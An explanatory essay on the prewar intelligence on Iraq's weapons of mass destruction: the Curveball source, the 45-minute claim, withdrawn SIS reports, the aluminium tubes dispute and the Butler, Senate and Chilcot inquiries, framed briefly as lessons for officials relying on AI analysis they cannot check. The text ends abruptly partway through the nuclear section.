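# Leaders, unverifiable intelligence and accountability after the Iraq weapons failure, with lessons for AI analysis

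## Iraq's missing weapons and the inquiries that followed

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, arguing that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a programme to make nuclear ones. Searchers later found no stockpiles and no such programme. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair had relied partly on judgements that their intelligence agencies based on secret sources, which neither man could examine for himself. Over the next thirteen years, committees and commissions in both countries worked out how the agencies had gone wrong and who should answer for it. They left an unusually full public record of leaders acting on expert analysis they could not check. Officials who act on AI systems' conclusions can face a similar difficulty, because they often cannot inspect or reproduce how a system reached its answer from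 the evidence.

### From Kuwait to the invasion

Iraq's past gave good grounds for suspicion. Its forces used chemical weapons in the 1980s against Iran and against Iraq's own Kurds. The *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reports that Iraq used 101,000 chemical munitions in the war with Iran alone. When Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he had chemical and biological weapons ready for use, long-range missiles in development and an active nuclear programme, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016). The usual term for all of these is "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD), though they differ greatly in power.

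In November 1990, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. The *Case Study* of Iraq, published by the presidential WMD Commission in 2005, traces how this discovery influenced American assessments over the following decade, when analysts did not want to miss another hidden programme.

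On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, for destruction under international supervision. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held. The resolution also banned Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the chemical, biological and missile inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear ones.

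Much of the later confusion came from what Iraq did next. It first hid weapons, and the inspectors caught it. Then, in the summer of 1991, Saddam decided to get rid of the existing stocks, and Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons without the supervision that would have proved it. It went on concealing other things, and admitted nothing about biological weapons until 1995. It had to disclose more that year when Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the manager of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. This record gave other governments and the inspectors little reason to believe Iraq when it said the weapons were gone.

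Inspections broke down in 1998. UNSCOM presented evidence that Iraq had put VX, a nerve agent, into missile warheads, and in August Iraq ended full cooperation. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraqi facilities in Operation Desert Fox. A year later the Security Council created a successor, UNMOVIC, but Iraq refused to let it in. For almost four years, no international inspectors were in Iraq to search for weapons. Lord Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary who reviewed the British intelligence in 2004, described the sources from that period as sparse. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reprints his full statement. British officials knew of this weakness at the time, and told ministers in April 2000 that "our picture is limited."

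The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the politics far more than the evidence. The British government judged that Iraq had no part in them. The Iraq Inquiry established that Bush nevertheless decided at the end of 2001 to pursue regime change in Baghdad. British ministers had been advised that they could not legally share that aim, so they made disarmament their objective and tried to persuade Washington to work through the UN. Lord Butler found that Britain's harder line in early 2002 was not based on new intelligence, and that no recent intelligence by itself made Iraq a more immediate concern than some other countries.

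In September 2002 Bush challenged the UN to deal with Iraq, and on the 24th the British government published a paper on Iraq's weapons that became known as the dossier. In November the Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, and UNMOVIC's inspectors entered the country later that month. Iraq delivered a declaration of its weapons activities on 7 December. British officials gathered from the American response that Bush meant to use force early in 2003 unless Saddam disarmed or fell. At the end of January Blair accepted an American timetable for military action by mid-March.

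The inspectors were finding very little. According to a later summary of their reports in Arms Control Today, they had no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, but they could not account for some of the material Iraq had once possessed. They also reported that Iraqi cooperation was improving. France, Germany and Russia wanted to let them continue. The British Cabinet decided to join the invasion on 17 March, Parliament endorsed the decision on 18 March, and the war began on the night of 19 March.

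### What the governments claimed and what searchers found

In an October 2002 speech, which the Sun Journal quoted after the war, Bush said without qualification that "Saddam Hussein still has chemical and biological weapons" and that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear programme. The British dossier made similar claims, including that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes and that it had sought uranium from Africa. The fullest secret American statement of the case was *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a paper dated 1 October 2002.

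The Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian specialists, tested these claims from May 2003 to September 2004. Charles Duelfer's *Finding the Truth* recounts that the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the group after Baghdad fell. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that he had found remnants of programmes but no weapons. He resigned in January 2004. Duelfer, a former UN inspector, replaced him and published the main report on 6 October 2004, with additions the following April.

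| | US agencies' judgement, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. Most agencies held this with "moderate confidence". | Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed. |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held between 100 and 500 metric tons of agent. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. There were no credible signs of later production, only a few old, abandoned munitions. |
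| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants to make more agent. | No stocks of agent and no mobile weapons plants. Iraq could have restarted a basic programme within weeks or months, but there was no sign that it was doing so. |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN range limit. | Correct. Iraq also had designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, none of which reached production. |

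The American agencies also judged that Iraq was developing drones, probably to deliver biological agents. The WMD Commission counted this judgment among the agencies' errors and said the missiles were "just about the only thing" they got right.

The Survey Group's other main conclusion was that Saddam wanted to recreate his weapons once sanctions ended, and had been deliberately vague about what he possessed in order to deter Iran. Blair relied heavily on this conclusion. In September 2004 he accepted that the evidence of actual chemical and biological weapons "has turned out to be wrong", then argued that Saddam had kept the intention and the scientists. That is a fair reading of the report, but the finding on intent has weaker support than the finding on stockpiles. The investigators had no written plan for rebuilding the weapons. They relied largely on interviews with Saddam, who by the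 investigators' own account was trying to shape his place in history, and with aides who often did not know the truth themselves. They also found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996.

The British government disagreed with some of the Survey Group's conclusions, which a Foreign Office minister, Denis MacShane, listed for Parliament in October 2004. One was that there was no evidence of Iraq seeking African uranium in the 1990s. MacShane wrote that ministers still believed credible evidence existed but that Britain could not share all of it with the group, so Parliament again had a claim about Iraq that it could not test.

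### From secret source to leader

Information from an informant in Baghdad goes through several groups of people before it reaches a president or prime minister, and each group works from what the last one passed on. A collector obtains the secret by running a human source, intercepting messages or taking pictures from above. Someone must then validate the report by checking whether the source is who they say they are, could know what they report, and really said what the report attributes to them. An analyst weighs the report against others and writes an assessment, a judgement that combines secret reports with other evidence. A careful analyst adds caveats, which are warnings about how limited or uncertain that evidence is.

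In Britain the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) runs the human sources. Davies (2005), in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*, divides the service into a Production side, which handles agents, and a Requirements side, which tells Production what the government needs to know, validates the results and circulates them. Analysts on loan to the Cabinet Office from other departments, not SIS, write the assessments. Their drafts go to the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials who agree a text for ministers. Its chairman has direct access to the prime minister. Sir John Scarlett, who held the post from 2001 to 2004, told the Iraq Inquiry that the chairman has the committee's authority and no separate status. Parliament normally saw none of this work. The JIC had never produced a public document before the dossier, so an ordinary MP had to judge the secret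 part of the case from the dossier and what ministers chose to say about it.

The American system has more agencies and more analysts. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), software searches the agencies' databases each day and builds a reading file for every analyst, who drafts papers from it. A manager approves each paper, often without reading the underlying reports, and may edit only the prose if the author is senior. One analyst's opinion can therefore reach the president before any equally expert colleague has looked at it, and the committee found several cases of this.

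A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is meant to guard against that. It is the most authoritative joint assessment the American agencies produce, and it goes to Congress as well as the White House. A national intelligence officer, a senior specialist who works across the agencies, oversees the drafting. Experts from each agency comment on the draft and then meet to argue over the text. An agency that loses the argument can put its dissent in a footnote. Outside experts usually read the draft before the agency heads approve it. The process typically takes three to six months.

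The October 2002 estimate on Iraq took about three weeks. Senators on the intelligence committee began asking for it on 9 September, because Congress was about to debate the use of force and had no joint assessment. The drafters borrowed language from existing papers, circulated a text on 23 September, held one all-day meeting on the 25th and had approval on 1 October. They skipped the outside review. The vice chairman of the council responsible told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", but the review is meant to test what everyone already believes, so expecting agreement was not a good reason to skip it.

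A leader at the end of either chain sees a conclusion and perhaps a summary of the reasons. He can call for the original report, but it gives an intelligence officer's paraphrase of what an informant said, and to judge it he would need to know the informant, the science and everything else in the file. The first British reporting on mobile biological laboratories, for example, came from an Iraqi defector who spoke to a foreign partner service. That service passed the account to SIS, and it reached ministers in a JIC assessment of April 2000. Blair could question his officials about the account but could not question the defector.

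The format of intelligence reports makes this worse. Every morning the president receives the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles with headlines. The WMD Commission read the ones on Iraq's weapons and concluded that the format left little room for doubt or nuance. It also noticed that a series of articles on one subject feels like mounting confirmation even when they all rely on a single source, which the reader cannot tell from the text.

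### The inquiries

The investigations overlapped, and some members served on more than one. Several looked for politicisation, the bending of intelligence judgements towards what leaders want, whether through pressure or because analysts anticipate the answer. Together they were the main instrument of accountability, the duty of office-holders to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, although the inquiries could mostly do only the judging. In order of publication:

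- 7 July 2003: the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003), on what the government told Parliament.
- September 2003: the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), on whether the JIC's assessments reflected the intelligence.
- 28 January 2004: the Hutton Inquiry, in which a senior judge examined the death of David Kelly, a British government weapons expert at the centre of a row over the dossier.
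- 9 July 2004: the first report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, on the quality of the American assessments.
- 14 July 2004: the Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), on British intelligence.
- March 2005: the WMD Commission, which Bush appointed to explain the American failure.
- 8 September 2006: the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), alongside a report on information from Iraqi exiles.
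- 2008: the same Senate committee's final reports, including one on whether officials' public statements had support in the intelligence.
- 6 July 2016: the Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, on British decisions from 2001 to 2009.

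## Secret sources that leaders could not check

Bush and Blair could not meet the informants, so they depended on their intelligence services to check them. For several of the reports that mattered most in 2002, the services did little checking or did it too late. When SIS rechecked its main human sources after the war, it came to doubt reporting from three of them that had supported JIC assessments and the dossier. The American claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories depended almost entirely on one man, whom the CIA could not question until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

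### What validation requires

An agent's report is already second-hand when an analyst reads it, because a case officer, the official who handles the agent, has written it up and sometimes translated it. If the informant is repeating what a friend told him, the account is third- or fourth-hand. The Butler Review argued that before anyone weighs what such a report contains, the agency has to establish that the chain behind it is sound. It listed the questions to ask, which come down to these:

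- Has everyone along the chain quoted the informant correctly?
- Could he have had access to the facts he claims to know?
- Does he understand the subject well enough to report on it?
- Could the other side be controlling him, or feeding him false information?
- What does he want, whether money, approval or something else, and could he be making it up?
- Can the agency confirm where the people in the story were and what they were doing?

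Usually only the agency that runs the informant knows enough about him to answer these questions. That creates a conflict of interest, so the agency also needs its own auditors to judge each case regardless of how valuable the reports seem.

The WMD Commission explained that analysts can test whether an informant's story is consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone in the job he says he had. A well-informed liar passes all of those tests, so operations officers also have to confirm the informant's identity, probe his motives and rule out hostile control. The CIA's operations directorate routinely attempted these checks even with informants it could not meet.

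Agreement between reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an agent says that a factory has started work and a satellite photograph shows lorries moving around it. The agent may have seen only the same lorries, in which case the photograph does not confirm that work has started. Butler's committee warned that pieces of information can be consistent without confirming one another.

After completing its checks, SIS issues a report containing the agent's information and an assessment of how reliable the agent and any sub-source are, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

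### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, claimed he had worked on a project to build seven mobile plants for making biological agents. American officials knew him by the codename Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed its account to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The WMD Commission did not name the country, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* identified it as Germany.

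The German service, the BND, would not give the Americans direct access to Curveball. It told them that he refused to speak to Americans and, several times, that he spoke no English. Kundnani (2011), drawing on a book by the reporter Bob Drogin, gives another reason. Curveball had said that Saddam was using German-made equipment, and the chancellor's director of intelligence panicked because German companies had already been involved in producing chemical weapons.

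The DIA's human intelligence branch did not try to validate him. Its officials told investigators that they were merely a "conduit", and that the source was validated if analysts found the information credible. The analysts found it credible because it was detailed and technically sound. So nobody in Washington was responsible for checking the source himself, which analysts cannot do.

There were warnings about Curveball from the start. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him to test whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The test was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover. By early 2001 the BND was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much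 of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile laboratories took at one site. Analysts discounted this, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive them.

Three other informants seemed to support him, with one report each. One of them, whom an Iraqi exile group had introduced to the DIA, was a known fabricator by May 2002. The DIA issued a notice saying so but did not recall his original report, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his. They started using the report again in July, and it went into the October estimate. Another of the three recanted in October 2003.

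The bluntest warning came over lunch in late September or early October 2002, when the head of the CIA division that dealt with the BND asked its representative for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny all this if asked officially. The division chief passed the warning on to three offices but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that the CIA had other evidence.

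On 19 December his deputy for the region, the group chief, argued at a heated meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the CIA should not rely on him. An analyst from the agency's weapons centre argued that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting and regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case. The assistant's draft summary played down the group chief's doubts and listed reasons for confidence, including a claim that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and it worked. Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later looked into this claim and found no such replication; there had apparently only been drawings.

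The group chief also remembered taking her concerns to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, and being told that judging Curveball was a matter for analysts. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but said he would have taken that view. The DIA took the same position, which left the judgment to analysts who had never met Curveball.

Accounts conflict over how far up the doubts went before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief said he told McLaughlin beforehand that Curveball could be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, but he did remember asking the weapons centre's analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances. The division chief also said that in a telephone call the night before the speech he mentioned problems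 with the German reporting to George Tenet, the CIA's director, but Tenet denied this.

The officer who had met Curveball protested in writing on 4 February. The deputy head of the CIA's Iraq task force offered to talk it over with him, but replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The deputy head told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had got this impression from newspapers and that nobody had pressed him. He took the matter no further because he believed the analysts and his superiors had already heard the officer's concerns many times.

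The WMD Commission could not settle the conflicting memories, but it was confident that the doubts reached McLaughlin in some form. It was less sure that he heard the full case, because the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it rose through the agency. The commission found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts to Powell. Powell said that Tenet and his top deputies had assured him the intelligence was "solid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The BND officer in charge of the case told the same newspaper that Powell's speech shocked him, because the Germans had always said that the story was "not proven". Both the CIA's records and the officer's account show that the BND did not vouch for the information, although it had agreed on 20 December to let the Americans use it publicly if they protected the source.

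Once investigators could work in Iraq, ordinary checks contradicted Curveball's story. His supervisors said that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme began. Travel records put him abroad in 1998, when he said he had witnessed an accident that killed twelve workers. The CIA did not disown his reporting until May 2004. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented it (Common Dreams, 2011).

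Butler's committee did not name the refugee whose account reached Britain through a partner service, but like Curveball he described seven mobile laboratories, six on the road and one on rails. SIS confirmed that he had worked somewhere that could have given him access to such information, but could not question him until well after the war. It then learned that the reports had left out an important technical detail. The laboratories he described would have produced a wet slurry, which does not keep well enough to stockpile. Even if his story had been true, it would not have supported the JIC's judgement that Iraq held recently made stocks. At least one mistake was therefore made after the informant spoke, and one interview in 2000 could have caught it.

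### What "45 minutes" referred to

The 45-minute claim came to SIS through an established source who was quoting a new sub-source. The report gave an average of 20 minutes and a maximum of 45 for moving chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack, but did not make clear which munitions these were or where they would be moved from and to.

Officials on the Assessments Staff, who draft for the JIC, concluded that the report referred to moving battlefield munitions from forward stores to nearby military units. The timing was unremarkable for such a move, and a well-organised army might hope to be quicker. The report was interesting because it implied that Iraq had such munitions near the front and a system for ordering their use. The timing would have been surprising if the report had referred to long-range missiles, as some newspapers later supposed.

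The JIC's assessment of 9 September 2002 left out the officials' interpretation and stated only that munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes". The published dossier repeated the ambiguity. The UK Government later defended the assessment's wording on the grounds that the source had not specified a delivery system. That was true, but the omission was the most important limitation of the source's report, and readers needed to know about it. One of Butler's witnesses proposed a better sentence, which attributed the claim to "a source" and added that the nature of the weapons and the context of their use were unclear. Blair said that he did not learn until after the war that the claim concerned battlefield weapons.

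The same figures appear in a foreign intelligence service's report from September 2002. American agencies later gave the Senate committee this report to support Powell's claim in his speech that Saddam had recently authorised field commanders to use chemical weapons, but the report did not mention any such authorisation.

After the war, SIS came to doubt one link in the chain behind the 45-minute report. By then the claim had been public for well over a year.

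### The reports of 11 and 23 September 2002

SIS issued its most influential late report on 11 September 2002, while officials were drafting the dossier. According to the report, Iraq had accelerated production of chemical and biological agents and was building more facilities around the country. SIS described the informant as "a new source on trial", meaning it had not yet established whether he was reliable. He had promised further critical intelligence soon.

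Sir Richard Dearlove, the Chief of SIS, mentioned the report to Blair's foreign affairs adviser on 10 September, before SIS had issued it, and briefed Blair himself two days later. By his own account, he stressed the source's potential but also said that the case was at an early stage and the source was unproven. The report came too late for the JIC's assessment of 9 September, but it reassured the people writing the dossier that Iraq was then making chemical and biological agents.

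The government's own specialists did not see it. Dr Brian Jones led the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS) that dealt with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He returned from leave on 18 September, six days before publication, to find his staff unhappy with the draft. He objected in writing the next day. The draft claimed that intelligence "shows" continued production of chemical agents. Jones wrote that his branch thought production probable but had seen nothing that showed it. He also questioned the times given for the use of weapons and the failure to distinguish chemical from biological ones.

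Jones's managers told him that a report he could not see justified the firmer language. Butler's committee concluded that he had been right on both points. It also noted that neither the Chief of Defence Intelligence nor his deputy was an intelligence specialist. SIS's own technical experts had looked at the report but had reached only a provisional view that it should be issued. The JIC had no reason to know that the DIS experts had not examined it.

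SIS issued a second report from the same source on 23 September, about the production of a particular chemical agent. In early October someone pointed out to SIS that the report mentioned glass containers, which armies do not typically use in chemical munitions but which had featured in the Hollywood film *The Rock*. After the invasion, SIS traced the supposed sub-source, who denied ever having provided the information. It did not withdraw either report until July 2003, when it judged the sourcing chain discredited.

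SIS was far slower to tell people about the withdrawal than it had been to circulate the original report. Dearlove told the Intelligence and Security Committee on 17 July 2003, according to a letter from his office that the Iraq Inquiry cites. In its September report, the committee said its members had seen the secret intelligence and understood why senior officials relied on it, but did not mention that SIS had since withdrawn it. Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, found out that month, when SIS asked his permission to show the committee the reports.

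Blair gave evidence to Lord Hutton on 28 August 2003 without knowing that SIS had withdrawn the reports. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* records that he and Geoff Hoon, the Defence Secretary, learned of the withdrawal only through Butler's work in 2004. That was about a year after the withdrawal, although Blair had heard about the source within a day of the first report. Nobody had told Hutton about the withdrawal either. Blair's spokesman said that SIS was still validating the intelligence at the time, and that Hutton had been looking into the 45-minute claim, not the wider picture. Neither explanation is very persuasive, because SIS had been confident enough to withdraw the reports, and one of them was the reason Jones's managers had given for overruling him.

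### Why so many sources failed

SIS's main sources supplied roughly three-quarters of its 2002 reports on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Two of them alone accounted for about two-thirds. This is how they looked to Butler's committee in July 2004:

| Source | What he reported | Standing after the war |
|---|---|---|
| An informant with high-level contacts in Baghdad | Accurate reports on some key issues, but hearsay on weapons production and stocks | Reliable only on some issues |
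| An established source | A new sub-source's account of chemical and biological programmes | Serious doubts about the sub-source |
| The new source on trial | The reports of 11 and 23 September | Withdrawn |
| Two further sources | A less worrying picture of Iraq's weapons | Still reliable |
| The refugee held by a partner service | Most of the reporting on mobile laboratories | Seriously flawed |

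The two sources that SIS still considered fully reliable after its checks had provided less alarming intelligence than the others. If SIS had finished checking the others before September 2002, ministers would have seen less intelligence, and it would have been less alarming.

Butler's committee did not think deception by politically motivated exiles was a major cause of the agencies' errors, although this is a popular explanation. The established source's sub-source did have links to opposition groups, but SIS warned its readers once it knew, and the later doubts about him had nothing to do with those links. American investigators similarly found no sign that an exile organisation had coached Curveball, who probably lied to secure asylum. They judged that informants from the main exile group had a negligible effect on the October estimate as a whole.

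The committee offered other explanations, several of them tentatively. Reporting chains were long, so a truthful agent might be passing on what a contact had heard from someone else. SIS asked reliable agents about matters well outside their usual territory, and their answers were more speculative as a result. It also trusted untried agents more than usual, because it had few sources and ministers urgently wanted intelligence. The underlying problem was that it was hard to recruit anyone close to the weapons programmes of a brutal police state, and SIS generally had no agents with first-hand knowledge of them. The committee also acknowledged that some informants might have told the truth before the war and had reasons to deny it afterwards.

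It was firmer about SIS's own checks. After budget cuts in the mid-1990s, SIS had put the officers who ran agents and the officers who checked their reports in the same teams. One witness told the committee that the checkers now answered to a team leader whose job was to produce results, and that they were increasingly junior because SIS had moved experienced staff into operations. A second witness agreed, and thought SIS had overrated some sources with dubious motives.

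Dearlove defended the merger, saying it was meant to make the people who ran operations responsible for the accuracy of what they delivered. SIS had brought in a tough new evaluation process between 1999 and 2001, but did not have the staff to apply it to every case at once. He accepted that SIS had not fully applied it in one of the Iraq cases, and blamed a shortage of experienced officers and the pressure to produce. The committee found that the same procedures had worked well on other countries, so it did not condemn the system itself. It concluded that SIS had applied its checks weakly on Iraq and had given them too few resources.

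Sir David Omand, the government's Security and Intelligence Co-ordinator at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry that because of its past successes SIS had "overpromised and underdelivered", and then had to "bust a gut" to generate intelligence. That pressure helps to explain why an unproven source who promised important secrets within weeks was so welcome in September 2002.

### Protecting sources from the people who could test them

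The case for secrecy is serious because a leak could get people in Iraq killed. CIA officers warned in January 2003 that if Curveball's identity became known, the family he had left in Iraq would die. An agency that loses an informant to a leak may also lose others, who will conclude that it cannot protect them. SIS thought its new source might become a major asset, and it expected the first weeks to be the most delicate. Butler's committee understood why SIS limited the circulation of the source's report, and it accepted that senior officials may sometimes take a broader view than their specialists.

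But SIS had already shared the report with a small circle of senior people, and the claim it kept from Jones's branch was a technical one about weapons production. His staff were among the few people in British intelligence who could judge such a claim properly. Keeping them out left the dossier with a stronger statement than the evidence justified. It also deprived SIS of the advice most likely to show whether its promising new source was reliable. The committee saw no evidence of an insuperable obstacle to letting them read the report.

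Secrecy also made the report hard to argue with. Jones could challenge only the evidence he had seen, and his managers would not show him the report. Similarly, the CIA shared its reports about Curveball's erratic behaviour with its own biological weapons analysts but not with analysts at other agencies, who kept reading his detailed descriptions without knowing that his handlers had trouble controlling him.

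Butler's committee recommended that agencies always look for a way to show technical reports to the best available experts while protecting the source. In Jones's case this need not have been difficult, because his staff could have assessed the chemistry without knowing the informant's name.

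## How analysts turned thin evidence into firm judgements

Poor sources explain only part of the failure. American analysts wrote in the October 2002 estimate that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons and "is reconstituting" its nuclear programme. Most of what they knew about those programmes dated from before 1991. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent a year working out how they came to write with such certainty.

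The committee's staff, many of them former intelligence analysts, began in June 2003 with nineteen volumes of assessments and source reports, about 15,000 pages. They read all of it, picked out the judgements that the reports did not support, and asked the agencies for any further intelligence that might. In October they also asked for any intelligence suggesting that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, had not resumed making chemical agents, or had given up biological weapons. By the end they had received more than 30,000 pages and interviewed more than 200 people.

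The staff ignored, as far as they could, what searchers had found in Iraq since the invasion, so that they saw only what the analysts had seen. They were testing whether each judgement followed from the evidence, so a judgement could fail the test and still be true. The White House refused to hand over the President's Daily Briefs, and the committee could not fully establish what the president had read.

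### Firmer words than the evidence allowed

The committee concluded that most of the estimate's major key judgements either overstated the intelligence or had no support in it, though the judgement on missiles was an exception. The intelligence reports showed that Iraq could make chemical and biological weapons, was trying to buy materials that could have helped, and had never properly accounted for its old stocks. An analyst could reasonably conclude from this that Iraq might have kept some weapons, but the reports did not justify saying that it "has" them.

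Only the key judgements, the summary at the front of the estimate, stated without qualification that Baghdad had chemical weapons. The main text was more guarded. Several analysts told the committee that "we judge that" Iraq had the weapons would have been closer to their view. That wording would have shown readers that the claim was the agency's judgement and not an established fact. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, quotes John McLaughlin's television defence of the estimate that July. McLaughlin admitted that the key judgements lacked proper qualification, but said that anyone who read the whole document would find "ample material for serious debate". That is true, but it did not help the people a summary is written for, who will not read the whole document.

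Other unjustified words stayed in the text in the same way. Analysts wrote that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production, but a CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that her colleagues did not believe this. At the drafting meeting, the DIA had proposed deleting "primarily". When the proposal failed, the DIA decided that the point did not merit a footnote.

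The estimate also contained a box that sorted its judgements by confidence. One of the high-confidence judgements was "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs." The agencies were admitting that they could see little, but their wording suggested that Iraq had more weapons than they could count. The committee noticed the same habit elsewhere in the text. Where the drafters did acknowledge gaps, they did not explain that the gaps might exist because the programmes were dormant.

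Haste made some of this worse. A Department of Energy analyst said that an estimate normally took several meetings and "a little bit of blood on the floor", and that this one had skipped the scientific argument. A CIA nuclear analyst wished he had added a caveat to the sentence about Iraq "vigorously" seeking African uranium. The State Department's objection to that sentence accidentally ended up in the section on aluminium tubes.

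But the committee did not think that more time would have fixed the main flaws, and most of the analysts agreed that their "bottom line" judgements would have stayed the same. Some of the thinking predated the three weeks of drafting. Prados writes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that in July 2002 the CIA already had a draft of the public paper that it later issued as a summary of the estimate. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the premise, and nobody planned to do that.

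### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes because they could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the isotope that a bomb needs. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". This view came largely from one centrifuge specialist at the agency's weapons centre.

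The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, published a different view the next day. The tubes were only half as wide as the centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990. Iraq was also haggling over the price and getting quotes from many suppliers, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret weapons project. Within a month the department had identified a likely ordinary military use for the tubes, in an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq made at its Nasser factory. Iraq had held more than 66,000 similar tubes there in 1996.

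In July 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes matched a centrifuge design from the 1950s by the engineer Gernot Zippe. The agency also saw a likeness to an older American design by Jesse Beams. The Senate committee set out the measurements:

| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm |
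| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | another aluminium alloy | duralumin |

The chart in the October estimate left out the rocket tubes. It also gave the wall thickness of Zippe's rotor as 2.8 millimetres, although Energy analysts had repeatedly pointed out that this was wrong. Zippe told them that his walls were no more than 1 millimetre thick. When Energy analysts asked at the drafting meeting which design Iraq was supposedly following, the CIA's specialist replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

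No agency denied that Iraq could have adapted the tubes for centrifuges. But one Energy analyst told the committee that if this was really Iraq's plan, "we should just give them the tubes." The Energy analysts thought Iraq would have to start a development programme from scratch, then run at least 12,000 machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

The CIA also cited Iraq's use of front companies and the price it had agreed to pay for the tubes. But Iraq used front companies even for goods it could import legally, and it could not import these tubes legally for any purpose. The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of a special project, but an American manufacturer quoted an Energy Department analyst $19.27 for something similar.

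The CIA's best evidence was the precision that Iraq demanded, which the committee accepted was unusually high for a rocket. Engineers who worked on American rockets said that inexperienced designers often ask for more precision than they need. In early 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed the Iraqi paperwork and found it consistent with this explanation. A ministry had wanted better rockets without a new design, and tightening the specifications was one of the few changes an engineer could make.

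### Who believed what about the nuclear programme

The CIA and the DIA judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center supported them, saying the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. The Department of Energy and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets.

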